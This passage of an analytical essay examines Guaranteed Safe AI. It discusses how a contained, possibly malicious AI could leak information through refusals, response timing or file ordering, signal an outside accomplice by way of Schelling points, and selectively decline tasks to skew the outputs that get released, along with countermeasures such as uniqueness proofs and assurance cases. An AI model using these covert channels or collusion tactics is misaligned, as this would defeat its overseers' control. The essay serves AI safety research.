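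Even when every task has a unique answer, an AI can convey up to one bit per task by either answering or refusing, and these bits add up. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* understood the proposal to mean that people can safely receive some number of hostile bits, *N*, and should therefore use the system at most *N* times. Nobody knows what *N* is, and the commenter thought it would depend on the period, because 1,000 bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 over a year. Giving each AI its own limit would be safe only if the AIs couldn't coordinate.

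Operators can reduce the information an AI can send through refusals by limiting how many they allow. If they retire the system at its fifth refusal, it can produce about 79 million different patterns of answers and refusals over 100 tasks, which carry about 26 bits instead of the 100 possible without a limit. They could also hold back all 100 answers until every one was ready. The AI could then send only one bit in total, but a single impossible task would block the other 99 answers.

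### Tiebreakers

Most engineering problems have many good answers. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad proposed narrowing them to one with a ranked list of perhaps 50 criteria, including some that people "don't even really care about". For a protective mask, the list would start with cost, weight and efficiency, then add criteria such as the smoothest possible shape and the most uniform curvature, until the AI had no room to engrave a hidden message.

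The first criterion keeps only the designs that do best on it, the second keeps the best of those, and so on until one design remains. A criterion that halves the number of candidates removes one bit of freedom, so 50 such criteria could reduce about a quadrillion designs to one. To remove the freedom in 1,000 independent details, the engineers would need more criteria, or criteria that each eliminate a larger share of the designs.

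The engineers could represent each valid design as a computer file and require the one that comes first in dictionary order. If there are finitely many valid files, exactly one comes first, so this rule alone makes the answer unique. But the AI would have to prove that no earlier file is valid, which could be as hard as the problem of the 24 clinics. Smoothness can be easier to work with because some measures of it, like the sum of squares for the gas units, have a single minimum that can be calculated directly.

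Some of the AI's choices affect only how a file describes a design. For example, a neural network with a layer of 100 units computes the same thing whatever order the file lists them in, so the AI could encode about 525 bits in the order. Engineers can prevent this by sorting the units by a fixed rule before anyone sees the file. If they can't find a workable rule, they can keep the network hidden and let people ask it only for its next action, but they would also have to prove that equivalent networks always give the same reply.

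But sorting the units doesn't determine the strengths of the connections between them. Many different settings would probably control a battery well, and proving that one is the best is usually infeasible. Uniqueness proofs are therefore better suited to a plan for the grid than to the small neural networks that davidad also hopes to take out of the container.

### Allowing a few answers

For cases where uniqueness is too hard to prove, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a less rigorous but more tractable alternative, which is to limit the entropy of the AI's choice. Entropy is the average amount of information in a choice, so a choice that is nearly always the same has low entropy.

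An average can understate how much information a single answer carries. Suppose an AI picks the standard design 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,023 alternatives. The entropy of its choice is about 0.18 bits, but its choice among the alternatives can carry almost 10 bits, and a malicious AI could save that choice for when it mattered most. A safer cap would limit the number of valid answers. If at most 1,023 designs provably meet the specification, the AI has at most 1,024 options, including declining, so it can convey no more than 10 bits per design, however it chooses.

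Lowering the cap may get much harder as it gets tighter. In a forum discussion of these proposals, one participant guessed that leakage of about a bit per sentence might be achievable in practice. A report of 1,000 sentences could then leak about 1,000 bits. Such a cap would stop an AI from smuggling out a gigabyte of data, but not a short message. The general problem remains open, and the British government's AI Security Institute asks researchers whether theory can limit how much information AI systems encode in their outputs, and how to prevent such encoding.

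### From confidential bills to oracles

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem". As Schroeder de Witt explains, a customer gives confidential data to a program that provides a service. The program's owner needs a copy of the bill but must not learn the data. The program could hide information in the exact amount it charges. If any bill from £100.00 to £109.99 looks plausible, it can choose among 1,000 amounts and send almost 10 bits.

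In a simple case, the customer can work out the bill and the owner can accept or reject it, so the program no longer chooses the amount. But Lampson suspected that guaranteeing confinement might be impossible in even moderately complicated systems. He advised reducing the capacity of any channel that people couldn't remove.

Lampson's problem also shows why limiting the answer isn't enough. Information can leave by routes that nobody intended for communication, such as response times and energy use, which a critic of GS AI worried about. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 delays, the timing of a one-bit reply can carry another 10 bits. Even with fixed delays and steady power use, the bit limit depends on the hardware behaving as the operators think it does.

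In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter condition called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would leave everything the second group sees unchanged. Let *w* be the full sequence of commands, let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the first group's commands, and let out(*w*) be what the second group sees. The condition is

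out(*w*) = out(purge(*w*)).

An AI that satisfied this condition towards everyone would be useless, because people would see the same things whether or not it did anything. Requiring a unique answer comes close to noninterference but keeps the AI useful. The specification and the world model already determine the answer, and the AI saves people the work of finding it. Apart from side channels, the AI influences only whether people receive the answer.

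Armstrong and O'Rourke applied a similar idea to oracles. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only give answers from a fixed list, which in the extreme case contains just "yes" and "no". To make a longer list, people could estimate the length of the shortest message that might lead to the oracle's release and allow only answers shorter than that.

This oracle doesn't have to prove its answers, so it can take questions whose answers can't be proved unique. For example, it could predict which of 32 companies' shares will do best over the next week, a choice that carries up to 5 bits. If its chosen company comes in position *r*, its reward could be (32 − *r*)/31, which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. But people do read this oracle's predictions, so a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely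 outcome likely just by naming it.

Several individually safe answers may be dangerous together. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe if people can check and reward the first oracle's reply before running the second. Otherwise, the oracles might collude. An oracle that cares about future rewards could also spread a harmful message over many replies, so Armstrong and O'Rourke want each oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer.

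A uniqueness proof has the advantage of holding whatever the AI's goals are. But if people make no assumptions about those goals, they can't assume that the AI treats each task separately, so they have to count its refusals over the system's whole life.

### When one bit is enough

Even a very small amount of information can do great harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting how much information leaks doesn't necessarily limit the harm when the sender is strategic, meaning able to reason about which information matters most. While an ordinary faulty program might leak an arbitrary piece of someone's medical record, a strategic one limited to a single bit could use it to reveal whether the person has a particular diagnosis.

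The receiver has to know what the bit means, but the sender and receiver may not need to agree on this beforehand. Two people who have to meet in a city but can't talk to each other may both choose the main station at noon. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. Two AI systems with similar knowledge might likewise both find it obvious which fact a refusal would signal. A contained AI could then refuse to plan the grid one evening to tell an accomplice outside that the operators are unprepared for an attack.

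Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would allow people to draw a conclusion about harm from a limit on information:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact.
- The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

A guarantee against a malicious superintelligence can't assume the first condition. The second is hard to establish when developers train many systems on much the same text. The third fails if the harmful fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, because one bit is enough to reveal it. People would then have to close the channel completely, which is impossible if the AI can decline to answer, because its choice to answer or decline can itself carry information.

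The third condition does hold for some serious dangers. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters of two bits each, so an AI limited to 26 bits couldn't spell out a new one. It also couldn't write a persuasive essay or send out a copy of itself. But 26 bits are enough to point to one entry among 67 million in a database that the accomplice already has. The protection therefore depends on what the receiver knows as well as the size of the message.

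*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes comparing how good a receiver's decisions are with and without the message. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. If a trader who can decode an AI's reports makes far better decisions because of them than one who can't, the reports probably contain hidden information, even if they look normal. This comes closer to measuring harm than counting bits does. But people have to know whose decisions to examine, and an accomplice may act only once.

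Schroeder de Witt concludes that security arguments have to cover what the parties could achieve together, as well as what they could say to each other. For GS AI, someone would therefore have to model what an accomplice might do after each possible signal. The bit limit was attractive partly because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

### The only answer can still be a bad one

Proving that only one design meets a specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Suppose exactly one mask design meets 50 criteria, but none of them covers allergies. If the material causes a rash, so will every mask the factory makes. Uniqueness is still a real improvement, because a malicious AI can no longer search through the valid designs for the most harmful one. The remaining risk is roughly what people would face from an honest AI working to the same specification.

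The risk isn't quite the same, because the AI can still choose which tasks to complete. Davidad said in the interview that if the AI doesn't give the answer, "they can't do any harm", but declining some tasks can raise the proportion of harmful answers among those released. Suppose 1% of tasks have a unique answer that is harmful in a way nobody has noticed. If the AI recognised these tasks, completed all of them and declined half of the others, the proportion would rise to about 2%. To raise it to 50%, the AI would have to decline about 99% of the harmless tasks, which the operators would notice. Declining can also do harm directly if people have come to depend on the system.

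Making an answer unique can also make it less robust. The easiest way to single out one design is to ask for the best by some measure, such as cost or weight, but the best design often only just meets the specification. In the original grid example, running the gas unit at half power left 50 megawatts to spare in the worst case. If the engineers asked for the plan that used the least fuel, the unique answer would be to run the unit at 100 megawatts, with nothing to spare. The proof would be just as valid, but demand one megawatt above the model's range could cause a blackout.

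Dalrymple and colleagues allowed for specifications that a system can satisfy completely, partly so that it can stop optimising. Requiring a unique answer makes the system optimise again. Engineers can partly solve this by ranking safety margins above fuel savings. For example, they could limit the cost and ask for the plan with the largest margin within that limit. They would still need to know which margins matter, and a design that maximises one margin may leave none in something they forgot to measure.

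### How much work has one right answer

A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked "what fraction of economically valuable work" would qualify if the proposal was to use such AIs only where people could formally verify soundness and uniqueness. Nobody in that discussion gave a figure.

The nearest thing to an estimate is davidad's 2026 guess that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify as problems with unique solutions. He didn't offer a calculation or a list of industries, and he described the share as possible in principle, given enough time to write the specifications. People would also need to be able to reliably audit what counts as a safety hazard in each use.

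He gave general reasons for optimism. He expected the scientific models behind the specifications to be fairly simple, because successful theories usually are. He also considered it fortunate that many well-defined problems concern critical infrastructure, where reliability matters most. But he thought auditing the models could take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. The programme doesn't expect to have useful modelling tools until the end of 2027.

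Davidad's figure is an estimate of how much of GDP the suitable tasks already generate, not how much AI would add. If AI made all of that work 20% more productive, GDP would rise by about 1 to 2.4%. The gain could be larger if cheaper products led to new industries, but his estimate doesn't cover that.

Grid schedules and delivery routes are good candidates, because people can often agree on what to minimise. A request for every known compound that meets certain limits is also a good candidate, because only one list is correct if it has to be complete and in alphabetical order. Inventing a new medicine is much harder to fit into this form, because people usually can't prove that no better molecule exists. For teaching, legal advice and most scientific research, people would struggle even to rank the possible answers beforehand.

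Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* discusses an AI that may only prove theorems. A contributor to it recommends saying exactly how a restricted AI would save the world, and expects most concrete plans to be either not very safe or not very useful. Davidad's masks and grid plans would clearly be useful, though he acknowledged that the restricted system would offer far less than an unrestricted one. In 2024 he had also conceded that such tasks might not be enough to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. To find out how to stop them, a system would probably need to answer questions for which nobody can write 50 tiebreakers.

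## Stricter standards of assurance

Aviation and nuclear power have long had standards for how much evidence is enough before people rely on a machine that could kill them. These standards are a useful comparison for davidad's rule about indirect influence because nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

### How rare a catastrophe has to be

Aviation regulators count a failure as catastrophic if it would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Such failures must be so unlikely that none is expected "during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems*, work out the failure rate this allows. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights over its life, averaging about 90 minutes each, so catastrophic failures can happen no more than about once per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

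The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark is at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. This is less strict, partly because a damaged core doesn't always harm the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

A threshold mentioned in the debate about GS AI is one catastrophic event per millennium. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the safety of critical computer systems, tentatively suggest 10⁻¹² per hour for existential risks, though they call all such figures speculative. For a single system that runs all the time, the thresholds compare as follows.

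| Threshold | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe per millennium | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 years |
| Damage to a reactor core | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |
| Suggested level for existential risk | 10⁻¹² | 114 million years |

The millennium threshold is about a hundred times laxer than the one for airliners, although an AI catastrophe could be much worse than a plane crash. The threshold would allow a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe in any century. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each system or to all of them together. If 1,000 systems are in use, limiting the world to one catastrophe per millennium means each system can cause at most one every million years on average.

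The right number also depends on what people will tolerate. About 3,200 people a year die on German roads, and Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that even 320 deaths, a tenth as many, would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them.

Davidad's rule has no numerical standard to compare with these, and setting one would be hard. It is clear whether an aircraft has crashed, but an AI's designs might slightly shift a million people's opinions, and nobody has decided how large a shift would count as a catastrophe.

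### What testing can show

If a system causes catastrophes at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance that it runs for *n* years without one is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. Testers who have seen no catastrophes in *n* years can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below one per thousand years, they need 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. The figure of three million miles for the self-driving car comes from the same rule.

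Bloomfield and Rushby use a different rule of thumb. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another *n* hours is about 50–50. This is consistent with the 3/*n* rule. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, the chance of lasting another *m* hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is a half when *m* equals *n*. To be 95% sure of one more year without a failure, testers would need to have already seen 19 such years.

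Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system meets the aviation standard. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, so even testing 1,000 copies at once would take over a century. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in 1993.

A thousand copies of an AI could complete 3,000 years of testing in three years, but that is enough only if the threshold applies to each copy separately. If it applies to all 1,000 copies together, the testers need three million system-years, which would take the same copies 3,000 years. The developer would also have to keep the same model in use throughout, because a new one might behave differently.

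When an AI's influence is indirect, testers also have trouble recognising failures. If they notice only one harmful case in 100, they need 100 times as many years to support the same conclusion. Some harms may appear too late to be counted, like the coating that poisons the soil after twelve years. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random, but a malicious system could wait until the test was over before causing harm.

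Airliners do meet their standard, because engineers combine testing with knowledge of how the aircraft works. Suppose they have examined a design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that *n* hours of testing without a failure can then support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without one. If the first few aircraft will fly for 100,000 hours in their first year, the engineers need only 10,000 hours of failure-free tests. If that year also passes without a failure, it supports a prediction for the second year, when more aircraft are flying.

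Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to start with that kind of confidence, but engineers can build the gatekeeper from ordinary software and examine every line. They could plausibly use this method to show that the gatekeeper rarely releases a plan that breaks the specification. But the method doesn't help with a plan that meets the specification and does harm anyway, which is how a malicious AI would try to influence people. Extending the period of use year by year also relies on early failures being survivable, and some changes to people's minds might not be.

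### An argument with no open doubts

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how engineers make a system such as an autopilot safe. They divide the work into eight steps and find only three in GS AI, though they say others may be implicit. The grid controller example shows what each step would involve.

| Step | For the grid controller | Explicit in GS AI |
|---|---|---|
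| 1. Describe the environment | Give ranges for wind and demand | Yes |
| 2. Say what the system should do | Supply the region cheaply | No |
| 3. Look for hazards | Notice that a plan could leave a hospital on one fragile line | No |
| 4. Write safety requirements | Require that supply never falls below demand | Yes |
| 5. Check the requirements against the hazards | Realise that a rule about total supply doesn't protect the hospital | No |
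| 6. Specify how the system works | Decide how plans pass from the controller to the gatekeeper | No |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Prove that each plan meets the requirements | Yes |
| 8. Make the overall case | Explain why all of this is enough to put the controller in charge | No |

Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important, the most difficult and the most likely to go wrong. Aviation's record supports them. By their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a mistake in verification, and all the failures involved requirements that didn't deal with the hazards. In the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The engineers hadn't dealt with that hazard, so a proof that the software met its requirements wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

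Most work on GS AI has gone into modelling and verification, but better verification does not strengthen the weakest steps. ARIA's newer tools for examining specifications are closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby want.

HAZOP, an engineering method for finding hazards, goes through a system's outputs with a list of prompts, asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. If an AI is allowed to influence people only through its work, an analyst using these prompts could find that it can send messages by varying its response time, or that operators can no longer run the grid when it withholds a plan. In *Assurance of AI Systems*, Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding prompts such as "is a lie" and "is biased" for AI. These additions don't make the list complete, and they say that hazard analysis isn't an exact science.

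The process ends with an assurance case, a structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby want this argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. Reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a step. Developers must refute each one or openly accept it as a residual risk, which they can do only if the risk is negligible.

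This standard is demanding but easier to meet than certainty. Developers must respond to a specific defeater, such as a reviewer's objection that the specification for a street lamp doesn't cover sleep. A general remark that they may have missed something doesn't count as one.

The case for a unique grid plan might pass review. If a reviewer asked whether the AI had hidden a message in the plan, the developers could answer that it had no other plan to choose. If the reviewer asked about refusals, the developers could answer that the operators hold back every answer until all are ready, which leaves the AI a single bit. The developers would still have to show that one bit can't do serious harm here, and defend the ranges for wind and demand.

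The case for davidad's rule in general fails because several of the doubts are still unanswered. Nobody has shown how to write specifications that cover every serious effect of a design on people's minds. The developers can't accept this gap as a residual risk either, because they can't call the risk negligible when nobody has estimated it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also rank arguments by strength. To address the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb, an engineer could calculate that the necessary arrangement of fuel is very unlikely, but it is much more convincing to show that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Davidad's two remedies for hidden messages differ in the same way, since training only makes such messages less likely, while a uniqueness proof rules them out.

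*Assurance of AI Systems* dismisses proposals for GS AI as "speculative", because of doubts that anyone can understand AI components well enough to keep faults out of them. This seems slightly unfair, since the gatekeeper is meant to work without such understanding. The gatekeeper closely resembles the "guards" that the paper recommends, which are simple, well-understood components that check the output of a complicated one. The paper describes guards as most useful when a result is hard to produce but easy to check, which is also the main idea behind GS AI. But it recommends them mostly for systems with a specific function and a known setting, where engineers can do the other five steps.

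### When finding nothing is evidence

Collman objected that davidad's experiment on hidden messages could support only the label "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe". That label applies to some extent to any assurance case, since reviewers can answer only the doubts they have thought of. The useful question is how likely they would have been to find a problem if there was one.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring this. One of their measures, from the statistician I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence *E* is if a claim *C* is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

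log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*)].

If the two probabilities are equal, the measure is zero and the evidence is worthless.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a design contains something harmful, and inspectors find nothing. That chance falls to about 1% if the inspectors would have caught nine in ten harmful designs, but only to about 9% if they would have caught one in ten, even though the inspection report would be equally clean in both cases.

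Researchers could find out how many harmful designs the inspectors catch by planting some and counting how many are detected. Davidad proposed an experiment of this kind. Its weakness is that people would have invented the planted messages, while a superhuman system would look for messages that people don't know how to find. Inspectors who catch 90% of the planted messages might catch almost none of the system's. Collman's label is therefore fair for the experiment, even if the experiment succeeds.

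The label doesn't fit everything in GS AI. A proof that covers all 301 ways of dividing 300 megawatts between two gas units rules out 300 of them, and that result doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched. But davidad's rule depends on both kinds of support. The proof covers what the specification mentions, while for effects on people's minds that the specification leaves out, the only support is that nobody has found any.

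### A working example

Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build a model that is both sound and informative for an important system. A general argument is unlikely to persuade him, but a working example could. It is reasonable to ask a research programme that began in 2024 for one, particularly as AI has since made proofs much easier to produce.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as areas where GS AI already has useful applications or soon will. These examples answer part of his doubt. A railway interlocking, which stops signals from sending two trains onto the same track, has a specification that matters and a model that engineers trust, and its designers know nearly everything it can do.

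To support davidad's rule, a demonstration would have to involve a capable general-purpose AI and some way for it to affect people. For example, researchers could ask one AI to design a park that meets a detailed specification, and secretly instruct a second AI to meet the same specification while making visitors more willing to support a new road. They would build both parks, or show them to people in virtual reality, and compare the visitors' opinions of the road.

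If the second park changed people's minds, the specification would have failed. If it didn't, the result would be encouraging but would apply only to that AI, that specification and that opinion. Hatfield-Dodds wants a harder demonstration, which would have to produce a numerical bound, such as "no park that meets this specification can change support for the road by more than two percentage points", that holds when people try to exceed it. Nobody has published such a bound for any design.

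ARIA's cancelled funding round for physical applications might have produced something similar for power grids or factories. The cybersecurity projects that replaced it could still provide valuable demonstrations of software that resists hackers, but these would not be evidence about an AI's influence on people's minds.

### Presuming that unproved systems are unsafe

Omohundro and Tegmark set a stricter standard than most of their critics. They called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI, and Omohundro believes a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe.

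As a claim about probability, this is hard to reconcile with aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby report that engineers verify aircraft software mainly through code reviews, static analysis and testing, "with very little formal verification". These methods are slow and expensive, but they have an excellent record on very complex systems.

Omohundro could reply that a malicious AI, unlike flight software, would look for gaps in its own safety checks. This is a good reason to treat an AI that might be malicious differently from an autopilot, and it makes the presumption much more plausible for such systems. It doesn't show that only a formal proof could overturn the presumption, since an AI with no way to act on the world can be safe without one.

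The presumption works better as a rule about who has to provide the evidence. Ammann argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, and that regulators already expect this of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Under this rule, people have to refuse to use a system until its developer has shown that it is safe, but they don't have to believe that an unproved system is probably dangerous.

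Davidad's rule doesn't meet Omohundro's standard. Nobody has proved that an AI whose influence passes only through its agreed work can't seriously harm people's minds, or even stated the theorem formally. Anyone who applied the presumption consistently would treat a superhuman system under this rule as unsafe until someone proved otherwise. They could still make exceptions for individual outputs, such as a unique plan for the grid, because the theorem exists for those cases.

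### Compared with the alternatives

Ammann defends GS AI mainly by comparing it with other plans. Its assumptions are at least explicit, and Ammann doesn't think they are obviously more numerous or contentious than those behind other plans, leaving aside a full solution to value alignment. On this view, GS AI is worth serious investment even if it might fail.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that outsiders can check a proof themselves, which would help rival companies or countries that don't trust one another. Developers can also reuse a world model and a specification when a new AI replaces the old one, so the cost per system falls over time, whereas a company that relies on testing has to test each new model again.

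By this standard, davidad's rule does well because it removes the easiest way to manipulate people. Rejecting the rule because it isn't perfect would be unreasonable if the only alternative is a superhuman chatbot.

But a comparison only ranks the options, and even the best one may be too dangerous. If the rule reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1%, that would be a large improvement, but most people would still refuse to board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. They can stay at home instead. The equivalent for AI is to wait or use a weaker system, and davidad's original plan was partly meant to make waiting easier.

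The word "guaranteed" could also encourage people to run more systems. If it persuaded them to run 20 systems with that label, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, instead of one unrestricted system with a 10% chance, the total risk would rise to about 18%, assuming that the systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that the minor risks of everyday AI may become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale.

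### What developers can show today

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Davidad, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all contributed to the resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It describes quantitative bounds on risk as a promising goal and compares them to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It also concludes that, with current models and methods, such techniques cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

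AI has become much better at proving theorems since then, but developers still don't offer that kind of assurance. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report expresses the likelihood of its main claims in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". For example, it claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect their behaviour in most situations. The company gives four reasons, and says each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

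Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But some of these depend on tests of how models behave, including tests of earlier models, so a model that can recognise a test could undermine several of them at once. The report also claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered enough of the ways its models could do harm. Collman wouldn't accept the same kind of claim about indirect influence.

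Three outsiders who work with METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, have checked some of this work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

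An argument that relies on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. It wouldn't apply to systems at or above human level, which are the ones Davidad wrote his rule for.

METR's assessments of the risk from AI automating research and development show a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Informed outsiders can evidently believe that a system is safe enough for now without thinking that anyone has shown this.

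The reviewers were also less independent than an air-accident investigator. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication of their review, although it removed nothing. For the November review, METR had much more access to private data, and Anthropic could redact non-public information. Airline rules require prompt reporting and impartial investigation, and regulators can ground a whole fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX in 2019.

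Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before there is much to audit. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. GS AI would improve on this, because an outsider can check the claim that "this plan meets this specification in this model".

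It is also unclear what happens when a company can't provide assurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a public exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's latest policy had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Aircraft makers don't have that flexibility, because they can't sell an airliner that regulators haven't certified.

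### The word "guaranteed"

The worker in the field who called the name a misnomer and the researcher who ranked GS AI above most other layers of protection can both be right, because GS AI could be unusually good protection without providing the guarantee in its name.

People also use "guarantee" for things that can fail. A shop that guarantees a kettle promises to replace it if it breaks. This works because the shop can compensate the customer, but nobody could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, so a guarantee for AI has to refer to the evidence that it is safe.

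Song and colleagues are more careful, writing that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". That condition is essential, but a short name like "guaranteed safe" leaves it out. ARIA's name for its programme, Safeguarded AI, avoids the problem because it indicates that there is a safeguard without specifying how good it is.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a practical suggestion that would suit GS AI whatever its name. Assurance cases are often too long for users to read, so they expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" that explains why a system is safe, how confident people should be and in what conditions they may use it. For the plan that keeps the gas unit at half power, it could be:

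*Supply will cover demand from 6 to 7 p.m. if wind provides at least 1,000 megawatts, demand stays below 10,100, and the other power stations and the battery work as described. We have not assessed the effect on prices or on individual power lines.*

For a superhuman AI under davidad's rule, an engineer could truthfully sign a statement that the system never talks to anyone and that each design it produces meets its specification. The engineer would also have to state that nobody knows how much the designs could change what people think.
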